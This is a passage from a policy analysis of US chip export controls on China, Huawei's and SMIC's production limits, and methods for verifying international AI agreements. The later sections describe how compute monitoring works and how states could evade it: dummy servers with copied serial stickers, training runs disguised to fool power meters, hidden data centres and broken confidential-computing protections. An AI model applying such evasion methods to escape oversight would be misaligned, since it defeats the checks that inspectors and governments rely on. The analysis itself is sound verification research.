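The MATCH Act matters most to allies. Its April version would have banned sales of advanced DUV machines anywhere in China and restricted five named companies, including Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have had 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington imposed them on allied companies. Negotiators have since replaced a complete ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that it get American permission.

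ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state agency Xinhua summarised a Politico report. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The dispute resembles the pipeline quarrel of the 1980s, but ASML would find it hard to defy Washington because it makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego.

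### Chips that report on themselves

Officials cannot follow every chip after it leaves the warehouse, so some supporters of controls want the chips to carry hardware mechanisms, built-in features that report or limit where or how someone uses them. To check a chip's location, a trusted server could send it a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

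distance ≤ (speed of light × delay) / 2

If a server in Singapore receives the right answer from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is farther away, since a poor connection could also cause the delay. The method fails if someone can copy the secret key that the chip uses to answer.

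Other mechanisms would limit how chips are used. A chip might stop working unless its maker renewed a digital licence every few months, or it might connect to only a limited number of other chips, so that its owner could run models but not train the largest ones. Such limits are harder to build securely than a location check, and a flaw could let a hacker shut down a customer's data centre.

Nvidia and other companies used to argue, through an industry group, that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November, with Congress close to requiring it, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show American auditors where the chips are. A machine's owner may find this software easier to tamper with than a feature built into the chip.

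These measures bind only buyers of the coalition's chips. Huawei has no reason to put an American location check in its processors, and most of the chips that Chinese companies already own don't have one. Tracking might also put buyers off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20, and Nvidia denied building them. Indonesia or Brazil might prefer a somewhat slower chip that the United States could not monitor. Hardware mechanisms are therefore most useful while the coalition's chips are much better than the alternatives.

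### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The best evidence that the export controls have worked is China's shortage of computing power. The United States has about five times China's share of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, and Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories name export controls as a cause of the shortage. They might exaggerate to win subsidies, but they are also contradicting Chinese officials and state media, who call the controls futile. Working around the rules is also expensive. One expert quoted by Lind and Mastanduno estimated in 2023 that a Chinese firm might need at least 3,000 of the weaker chips Nvidia then sold in China to match 1,000 H100s.

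Lind and Mastanduno put more weight on what Chinese companies have achieved despite the controls. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled American ones although the company reportedly used far fewer and less advanced chips. They suggest that scarcity may speed up Chinese innovation by forcing engineers to write more efficient code. That is possible, but the study they cite for the general effect concerns American anti-dumping duties on Chinese exporters rather than export controls, and it measures innovation by counting patents. Anthropic replies that developers need compute to discover efficient methods, because this takes many experiments. It also notes that Beijing was subsidising its chip industry years before the controls began.

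The earlier formula for turning a compute gap into a time lag gives a rough check. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every year, a developer with one fifth of the leader's compute should trail by

log₁₀(5) ≈ 0.7 years, or about eight months.

If the compute requirement falls tenfold only every two years, Chinese models should lag by about 17 months. The actual lag is some months, so Chinese developers seem to be doing about as well as expected given their compute, or better. National totals are a crude guide to how much compute one company can use, but the result suggests that compute matters and that China's shortage has held its developers back.

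The export controls may not have caused all of China's chip shortage. Anthropic acknowledges that Chinese laboratories also lack the revenue and capital to buy as many chips as their American competitors. In 2026 Beijing's import limits made the shortage worse, so the high price of an H200 server in China is partly a result of Chinese policy.

Evasion also makes the results harder to interpret. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. American government and media reports claim that DeepSeek trained a recent model on banned chips. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models in data centres in South-East Asia, which the rules allowed at the time. Lind and Mastanduno see evasion as a sign that the controls are failing, while Anthropic sees it as the reason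 Chinese developers have kept up.

Both could be right, because a potentially powerful policy can be weak in practice. Gregory Allen, an analyst of the controls, observed in 2024 that Washington updated them about once a year while Chinese buyers looked for loopholes every day. Washington then went almost two years without a major update. The remote-access rule should provide better evidence. If officials enforce it and Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, Chinese developers were probably relying heavily on rented American chips. If the gap stays the same, they may no longer need those chips as much, or they may have found another way to get them.

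## China's chip industry and how long the leverage lasts

O'Keefe warns about a Chinese chip industry but doesn't say how much China would have to achieve. China might make enough chips to run AI models for its own companies, police and army. With more and better chips, it could train models as good as the leading American ones. With more still, it could supply countries the coalition had shut out.

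The coalition would lose a different kind of leverage at each step. Once China can run models on its own chips, other countries can no longer limit how widely it uses AI, including for surveillance. Once it can train frontier models on them, an embargo no longer keeps it behind. And if it has chips to export, countries like Indonesia or Egypt could reject the coalition's safety rules and still build large data centres. Exports would damage O'Keefe's plan the most, because it relies on promising chips to persuade countries to join.

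### What Huawei can make

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells them under the name Ascend. This year's Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR has slower, cheaper memory and suits the first stage of answering a question, when the model reads the prompt. The 950DT has high-bandwidth memory, which makes it better for writing the answer and for training. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the 950 does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and about a seventh as much as Nvidia's B300. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* places the 950PR higher, between the H100 and the H200. The two probably disagree because they compare different number formats. The 950 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot do natively, and is about as fast with them as the H100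 is with 8-bit numbers.

Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its new SuperPoD links up to 8,192, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei competes best. But messages between distant chips in a SuperPoD pass through shared links that may be congested, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to calculate how much time this wastes.

In September Huawei moved the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from the end of 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026) reports that the chip has 20 percent more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's B200 but less than half the arithmetic speed. An earlier launch will not help much if Huawei cannot make enough chips, and the company has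 admitted that supply is falling short (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Huawei recently raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60 percent, blaming scarce components, according to The Straits Times (2026, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*).

China can already run models on its own chips, though it has fewer of them than it wants. DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to operate its models. Training models on Chinese chips is harder. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, according to Epoch AI. It went back to Nvidia chips and still relied on them to train large models as of December 2026.

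Chip exports have barely begun. Huawei is exploring sales to Malaysia and Egypt. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* describes a cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips in the port city of Shantou, worth about $150 million, that serves customers abroad. Their requests and the models' answers travel through undersea cables, so no chip has to leave China and a coalition could not stop this trade at a border. But while Chinese companies are short of Ascends, each chip used for foreign customers leaves one fewer for them.

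### Factories without EUV machines

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's new processors, has to print them with DUV machines. According to Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, these use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. To draw lines finer than one exposure allows, SMIC prints a single layer in several passes. Each pass takes time and may be slightly out of line with the others. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, while TSMC needs about three for similar chips.

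SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the yield, which is the share of chips that work, is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the chip. In Epoch AI's example, if 70 percent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12 percent of chips measuring 800 would. Huawei's 2025 chip contained two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and in the 950 they measure about 400. With the same number of defects, this reduction would raise the yield from about 18 to 35 percent. The price is less computing power in each chip.

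Huawei's long-term answer is LogicFolding, its name for stacking one layer of circuits on top of another. The first Ascend chip to use it should arrive in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack much denser layers. Two European firms, EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands, make many of the machines that join such layers, and export controls mostly don't restrict their sales. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. The coalition could tighten its controls on these machines, but only if Austria and the Netherlands agreed.

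China has also begun to build its own immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that a Shanghai company, Aishengna, planned to deliver about five this year and 20 in 2027. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s, and *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the news as an embarrassment for that forecast. The forecast could still be right, since about 25 machines are far from commercial scale and a factory needs them to run reliably around the clock.

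*Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives 2038 as the date for a viable Chinese machine for making 7-nanometre-class chips. Chinese factories would also need photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on a wafer, but Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the kind these machines use.

China is further from making its own EUV machines. China AI Semiconductor, a website that tracks the industry, cites a December 2025 Reuters report that China had completed a prototype in Shenzhen and expected the first working chips between 2028 and 2030. In October 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited an EUV light source with an output of about 15 watts. ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. The start-up hopes to sell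 its source in three to five years, but the light source is only one component of an EUV machine, and a complete ASML machine contains hundreds of thousands of parts.

Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that Beijing publicises prototypes partly to convince Washington that US controls are pointless. A prototype that prints a few chips by 2030 would be consistent with both the Reuters report and these doubts.

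### How many wafers?

Reports about China's capacity to make advanced chips seem to contradict one another. One set of figures comes from udn's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, and another comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Chips come in generations with names such as "7-nanometre", and a smaller number means denser circuits.

| Source | Wafers a month | What the figure covers |
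|---|---|---|
| udn | About 30,000 in 2025, over 500,000 by 2030 | "Advanced" wafers from Chinese chipmakers; the 2030 figure is a plan |
| Tom's Hardware | 100,000 after a two-year expansion, 500,000 by 2030 | 7- and 5-nanometre wafers; both figures are goals |
| Tom's Hardware | 30,000–50,000 in 2025, 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 | Everything at 22 nanometres and below |
| SemiAnalysis | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC only, 7 nanometres and below; a forecast |

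China hopes to reach the half-million figure in 2030, while SemiAnalysis estimates what SMIC is likely to have much sooner. The starting points differ partly because some figures describe a whole year and others its end, and because some cover the whole country and others a single company. Some disagreement remains, since Tom's Hardware describes the goal it reports as a five-fold increase, which implies about 20,000 wafers at the start, less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure for similar chips.

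The goal looks ambitious from any of these starting points. China would have to increase capacity by 84 percent a year to get from 80,000 wafers in 2027 to 500,000 in 2030. SemiAnalysis, which calls its forecast conservative, expects growth of 33 percent in 2027, and at that rate China would reach only about 190,000 in 2030. Reaching 500,000 would require extra DUV capacity for hundreds of thousands of wafers, which is why the bill in Congress to restrict DUV sales matters so much.

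### The memory shortage

For now, high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei more than processors do. SemiAnalysis calculates that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend processors. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the American ban of December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, only 240,000 of them with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million would be 950PRs with slower memory, and the rest would depend on stockpiled or smuggled stacks.

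China's largest memory maker, CXMT, began mass production of HBM3E, the high-bandwidth memory in Nvidia's H200, in November. Morgan Stanley puts its yield at about 40 percent, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Memory Blockade Springs A Leak* (2026). This is a real advance, but Epoch AI's calculations already assume that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory by 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025.

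Even with that growth, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028 if it uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia would have about 11 times as much usable memory and would get about 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte:

11 × 9 ≈ 100.

In 2026 the corresponding figures are 73 and 2.7, which multiply to a gap of almost 200 times. Chinese memory production is catching up, but Nvidia's better processors cancel much of the gain. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

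### From chip output to outsider share

Estimates of China's position range from 1 to 20 percent of America's, mostly because they measure different things. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The forecast comes from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. *China's AI Chip Deficit* bases those figures on Huawei making two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, far more than most analysts expected. Its central case assumes half as many chips, which would give Huawei under 3 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027.

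Anthropic therefore presented McGuire's upper case as a simple prediction, which made China look stronger than McGuire thought likely. Later estimates have moved towards the upper case. Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026, which is halfway between McGuire's two assumptions and equal to just under 4 percent of Nvidia's compute. In June 2026, Feith told Congress of a lower estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which put Huawei's output at 1 to 2 percent of that of the whole United States.

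Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated that China's compute in 2025 was 14 percent of America's. AllMind AI's *Can China achieve AI supremacy?* gives the underlying figures: about 5 zettaFLOPS in China and 35 in the United States, where one zettaFLOPS is a billion trillion calculations a second. Bernstein counted the compute each country had, while McGuire and Epoch AI counted what two companies make in a year. China's total includes chips that Nvidia sold it in earlier years, so the figure is weak evidence of whether China can supply itself.

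If outsiders have a fraction r of the members' compute, the outsider share is

x = r / (1 + r).

| Estimate | What it compares | r | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, central case | Huawei and Nvidia, output in 2026 and 2027 | Under 3%, then 1% | Under 3%, then 1% |
| McGuire, upper case | The same | 4%, then 2% | 3.8%, then 2.0% |
| Epoch AI | Huawei and Nvidia, output in 2026 | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Institute for Progress | Huawei and the United States, output in 2026 | 1–2% | 1–2% |
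| Bernstein | China and the United States, compute in 2025 | 14% | 12% |
| UN scientific panel | China and the United States, largest 500 AI supercomputers | 20% | 17%, or 15% of the world total |

All of these shares are far below the 39 percent at which the strict club in the earlier example loses its advantage if outsiders do not react to exclusion. If exclusion doubles the risk from outsiders, the club loses its advantage at 17 percent. Huawei's output is far below that, but the UN panel's estimate of existing compute is close to it. Existing compute is the better guide to present danger, because a developer can train a harmful model on imported chips as easily as on domestic ones. The table also leaves out outsiders other than China. About 10 percent of the compute in the UN panel's list is in neither China nor the United States. If a club of democracies also excluded the countries that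 hold half of that, the outsider share would be 20 percent.

New production should push China's share down for a while. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies had the equivalent of 1.16 million H100s at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and compute abroad, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. On Bernstein's ratio, the United States would have had about 8.1 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to add 23 million in 2026 and Huawei to add 0.88 million. Other Chinese designers might add another 0.2 million. If China received no foreign chips, its share would fall from 12 percent to about 7 percent in a year. The 600,000 H200s that Beijing is holding back in Hong Kong equal more than half a year of Chinese production and would raise the share to about 9 percent.

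Forecasts for the 2030s differ much more. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for China, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would give an outsider share of 11 to 15 percent of new compute even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028. Bernstein thinks China could match America's total by 2035, helped by how fast it is building power plants. If China climbed steadily from one seventh of the American total to parity, it would pass 17 percent in late 2027 and 39 percent around 2033.

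Epoch AI's forecast is more convincing up to 2028, because it is based on memory factories that already exist or are under construction. Even Bernstein expects China to be well behind in 2030. Bernstein's forecast for the mid-2030s is a useful warning that electricity could become America's bottleneck, but it depends on China spending almost $1 trillion and doubling the efficiency of its chips.

O'Keefe's condition is therefore only partly met so far. China's own chips have weakened the threat to stop it from running AI, but most of the leverage over training AI and almost all of the leverage over third countries remain.

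### Have the controls sped China up?

Critics of the embargo argue that it is creating the industry it was supposed to prevent. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that China would learn to make its own chips if it couldn't buy American ones. Nvidia's falling market share supports this. Bernstein estimated that Nvidia had 66 percent of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2024, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in spring 2026 that its share had fallen to zero. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion this year.

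But Anthropic points out that Beijing's drive is older than the controls. China launched Made in China 2025, its plan to lead in high-technology manufacturing, in 2015, and a state chip fund also dates from well before the October 2022 rules. Washington did not restrict Huawei until 2019.

One claim concerns the supply of chips and the other concerns demand for them. Beijing was paying for chip factories long before 2022, but Chinese internet companies still preferred Nvidia, so Huawei had money but too few demanding customers. The controls helped bring it those customers and gave Chinese engineers a reason to improve CANN, Huawei's much weaker equivalent of the software that makes Nvidia's chips easy to use. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which Chinese laboratories find faults, Huawei fixes them, and the chips become more attractive.

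Beijing also pushed companies towards Chinese chips. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told large AI companies that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor, according to udn's summary. Chinese regulators also privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia after Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep the country dependent, a remark officials found insulting. In that case, Washington's offer to sell chips, and the reason it gave, pushed Beijing towards self-sufficiency.

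McGuire thought in December 2025 that Beijing's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. The following year Washington offered the H200, and Beijing held most of those back too. That makes his explanation less likely, although Beijing may still be waiting for Blackwell chips. Beijing's resistance to the H200 also means lifting the controls would probably not win back the market Nvidia has lost.

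Huawei could already sell more Ascend chips than it can make, so the extra customers it gains from the loss of Nvidia mainly push up prices. The higher profits may pay for better chips in the 2030s, but today the controls on memory and chipmaking machines hurt Huawei more than the loss of Nvidia helps it. This favours the position of ITIF (2025), an American technology policy think tank, which opposes broad chip bans but supports allied controls on chipmaking machines.

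Controls on machines have a similar side effect. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told investors that Chinese customers have little reason to develop alternatives while they can buy from his company, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc hé lộ “trái tim” của cỗ máy EUV*. He has a commercial interest in this claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. Aishengna built a DUV machine even though ASML still earned about 16 percent of its revenue in China in the first half of 2026. China has never been able to buy an EUV machine, and it still has no commercial one of its own. The difficulty of building a machine seems to matter more than the motive to build it.

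Some forecasts of self-sufficiency are easy to misread because they measure Chinese suppliers' share of what the country's companies buy, not whether those companies can get enough. Bernstein expects Chinese toolmakers to supply 52 percent of the country's chipmaking equipment in 2028, up from 28 percent this year. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* reported that Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86 percent of the country's AI chips by 2030. A country that banned every foreign chip would immediately reach 100 percent but might still have far too few chips.

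### Cheaper training and AI-assisted chip design

China's share of compute can shrink while the amount it has grows large enough to be dangerous. McGuire put the largest data centre operating in late 2025 at about 275,000 H200s. Huawei's output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and an H100 does about as much arithmetic as an H200. Roughly 375,000 of that comes from 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training, but the remaining 505,000 or so is still more than that data centre has. If Beijing gathered these chips in one place and solved the software problems, it could attempt a training run on the scale of recent American frontier runs.

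Chinese developers will need fewer chips each year to train a model of a given ability. If the compute required falls tenfold every two years, as in the estimates cited earlier, a run that needs 300,000 chips today will need about 30,000 in 2028. American developers benefit from the same savings, so the savings don't help China catch up with the best models, which is what matters for a lead in cyber operations or weapons design. But helping a terrorist make a pathogen takes a fixed level of skill, and Chinese developers will be able to train a model that has it on Chinese chips long before China's chip output matches Nvidia's. An embargo can delay this but probably cannot prevent it.

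Anthropic expects advanced AI models to shorten semiconductor research and development, which would most help the country with the best models. But AI will probably help more with software than with hardware. Adapting programs from Nvidia's software to Huawei's is ordinary coding, which AI agents already do well, and Chinese models may be good enough for it. Raising SMIC's yields or building an EUV mirror requires thousands of physical tests, and better software cannot cut a wafer's time in the factory to a day. China could therefore close the software gap within a few years and remain far behind in lithography.

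### Bargain now, or widen the lead first

This suggests that the coalition should bargain now. China is short of memory chips, its laboratories still train on Nvidia's chips, and no other country can supply it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that a lack of manufacturing capacity would be the main constraint on Chinese chips from 2026 to 2028 but should ease considerably within about five years. If he is right, what the coalition can offer today may be worth little by 2031.

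This argument depends on two assumptions: that powerful AI will still need governing in the 2030s, after the leverage has gone, and that an agreement signed now would last that long. The second is doubtful. If Beijing kept its promises only to obtain American chips, it could drop them once it had enough of its own. The agreement would need to give China other reasons to stay, such as its own fear of AI accidents. It is also unclear whether Beijing wants the chips enough to make concessions for them. WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware will not by themselves prevent China from developing advanced AI, and Beijing's treatment of the H200 is another reason for doubt.

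Anthropic, which expects powerful AI by 2028, draws the opposite conclusion, that Washington should widen its lead before it negotiates. This assumes that AI will transform the balance of power before China can make enough chips. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, argues in a brief that if the important advances take ten years or more, China will probably have its own chip industry by then, and the controls will mainly have cost American companies revenue while speeding up their rival.

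The choice can be written as a bet. Let A be the value of the agreement that the coalition could get now. Let B be the value of waiting if powerful AI arrives while China is still short of chips, and C the value of waiting if China catches up first. If p is the probability that powerful AI arrives first, waiting is better when

p × B + (1 − p) × C > A.

With invented values of A = 5, B = 8 and C = 2, waiting is the better choice if p is above 50 percent. The rapid progress of AI in 2026 is a reason to set p fairly high. But B may be lower than Anthropic hopes, since China might prefer sabotage to concessions if it faced a decisive American lead. And if Beijing would refuse any reasonable deal today, A is close to zero and little is lost by waiting.

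Huawei's foreign memory runs out this year, and the large Chinese memory factories will not reach full scale until the end of the decade. These chip forecasts suggest that China's dependence, and with it the leverage over China, is likely to peak around 2027 or 2028. This partly supports Anthropic, because leverage should grow a little before it declines. But if the two governments started talks in 2028 and took as long as the superpowers did to reach their 1972 agreements, they would finish in 2030 or 2031. By then, Huawei plans to be selling stacked chips and CXMT expects to have far more memory to sell.

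The coalition could open talks in 2027, keep its controls in place while it negotiated, and release chips in stages as China met its commitments. Lifting the controls beforehand would be a large concession. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute in one year than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

This timing matters only if the coalition's entry rule would let China join based on its conduct. The coalition could then offer China membership, and that offer will probably lose value after 2028. If the rule excludes all one-party states, the coalition can use its control over chips only to slow China down, and it loses nothing by refusing to talk while that control lasts.

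## Checking compliance between rivals

A coalition that released chips to China in stages would need to know whether China was meeting its commitments, and the Chinese government would want the same assurance about American laboratories. Neither government would take the other's word. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) looked for checks that would work even if each side tried to evade them.

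Some promises are easy to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a model or a shipment of chips has arrived. Rules about what happens inside data centres are much harder to check. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with such rules but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expected the same effort to bring only limited results for AI in weapons.

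### What inspectors would have to establish

If a treaty banned large training runs unless the developer first passed safety tests, inspectors would need to know how many chips each state has, where they are and what they are used for. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide this into four questions: whether the state has described its declared work truthfully, whether that work obeys the rules, whether the declared data centres are also doing undeclared work, and whether the state has other data centres that it has not declared. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so good answers to three of these questions are of little use if inspectors can only guess at the fourth.

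Unlike a new missile, a finished training run leaves no visible trace, because the machines look the same before and after it. It is also harder for a government to prove that no team in the country is developing a capability than to demonstrate one by using it. Chips make the problem more manageable because their supply is limited, so the more of them inspectors can account for, the fewer are left for secret work.

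Dangerous uses of a model are the hardest to check, because a group needs far fewer chips to hack a bank with a model than a company needs to train one. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and acknowledge that smaller uses of a frontier model might be dangerous too. Some proposed treaties would restrict research into better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, including several for finding covert projects.

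The main methods differ in how much they expose and how soon states could use them:

| Method | What it can detect | What the inspector learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from factory to data centre | Missing or diverted chips | Who owns the chips and where they are | Parts of it exist, but no worldwide register |
| Satellites | Large undeclared data centres | Size, cooling and power supply | In use |
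| Power meters | Large training runs | How electricity use varies over time | Promising in simulations |
| On-site inspections | Whether declared chips are present and working | Layout, equipment and security | Available, but expensive |
| Reports from the chips | What code and data a chip has used | Potentially everything, unless encryption limits it | Features exist, but hackers could probably defeat them |
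| Re-running samples of work | False descriptions of declared work | Models, data and code, unless a sealed facility protects them | Needs more research and trusted data centres |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that employees know about | Whatever employees disclose | Quick to set up, but of uncertain reliability |

### Finding the chips

A register could record each chip's serial number, owner and location from manufacture to destruction. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assess methods American officials could use to check such records, and a treaty could adopt most of these methods. They consider paperwork weak evidence because sellers can forge documents and hide behind other companies. They rate random checks more highly. Officials would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby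 American embassy. An owner who had smuggled the chips abroad would struggle to get them back in time.

Inspectors can also visit, but the three men charged with diverting Supermicro servers to China allegedly fooled them by leaving dummies with copied serial-number stickers in place of the real machines. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to read the machines' labels and also test that the machines work. Video inspections cost less, but AI can now fake a live video feed. Location checks built into the chips work only after the chips are installed and connected, so they would not detect a theft on the way from the factory.

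If a state has replaced 5 percent of its declared chips with dummies, inspectors do not need to examine many to find out. Their chance of finding at least one dummy among n chips chosen at random is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

Checking 59 chips gives inspectors a 95 percent chance, and checking 90 gives them 99 percent, even if the state has declared a million. But this works only for chips on the register. Inspectors could examine every declared chip and learn nothing about a warehouse the state left off it.

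In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how small a data centre must be to escape notice. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with a tenth of that computing power can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In one test they cite, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones.

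A government could try to hide a data centre by building it underground or disguising it as a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be hard to hide. Their estimates rely on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Sales records help narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. The other 4.5 million included 1.12 million that it attributed to China. Many of these untraced chips probably have ordinary owners, but there are enough of them that some could supply a large secret project.

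### Finding out what the chips are doing

During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results. The data centre's electricity use rises and falls with this cycle, whereas answering customers' questions produces no steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that could pick up this rhythm from outside, without the operator's help. It detected nearly all undisguised training runs. The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step, but in small experiments this required roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model.

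Kimpson and colleagues have not tested the method on a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm could set off a false alarm. Measuring how much computing was done is harder than recognising a training run. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), it is still an open question how tightly power readings can limit hidden computing.

The chips themselves could provide much more detail by keeping signed records of the code and data they used. To protect secrets, inspectors could use a feature called confidential computing, which lets a program examine encrypted data and release only the result. They could learn whether a model had passed a safety test without seeing the model. Nvidia and Huawei have each built or announced a version of this feature, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a trial with Anthropic.

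However, Baker and colleagues found that researchers with small budgets had repeatedly broken similar protections, and a government could spend far more. Manufacturers often cannot fix the flaws that make this possible in chips they have already sold. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion.

Inspectors could also rerun part of the training a developer has declared. The developer would save copies of its model at several points during training, along with the code and data. When it saved each file, it would give inspectors a short digital fingerprint of that file, so that it could not substitute another one later. Inspectors would then choose a stretch of the training, rerun it and check whether they got nearly the same result. A skilled cheat might still invent a record that passed this test, and researchers are working on ways to catch such fakes.

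The repeated run would need a computer that neither side could use to steal the model or tamper with the test. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would help build and guard. Separate devices attached to ordinary data centres could record power use or the data passing between chips. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might produce such devices within several months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the software to interpret the readings has unsolved problems and precise checks might require a device for every chip. Their caution seems justified, since a working device is only part of a system that both governments would trust.

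### Relying on people

A secret project also needs people who can keep quiet. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Without any new technology, a treaty could let employees meet inspectors privately and offer rewards for reporting violations. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a government project would face much more danger than an American who reported a private company. A government could also choose loyal staff and keep them away from interviews. As AI systems take over more of the work, a secret project may need fewer people.

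Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other government's permission. But a government that learns of a violation from a spy or a hacked computer may be unwilling to show its evidence, because that could reveal the source.

### When China makes its own chips

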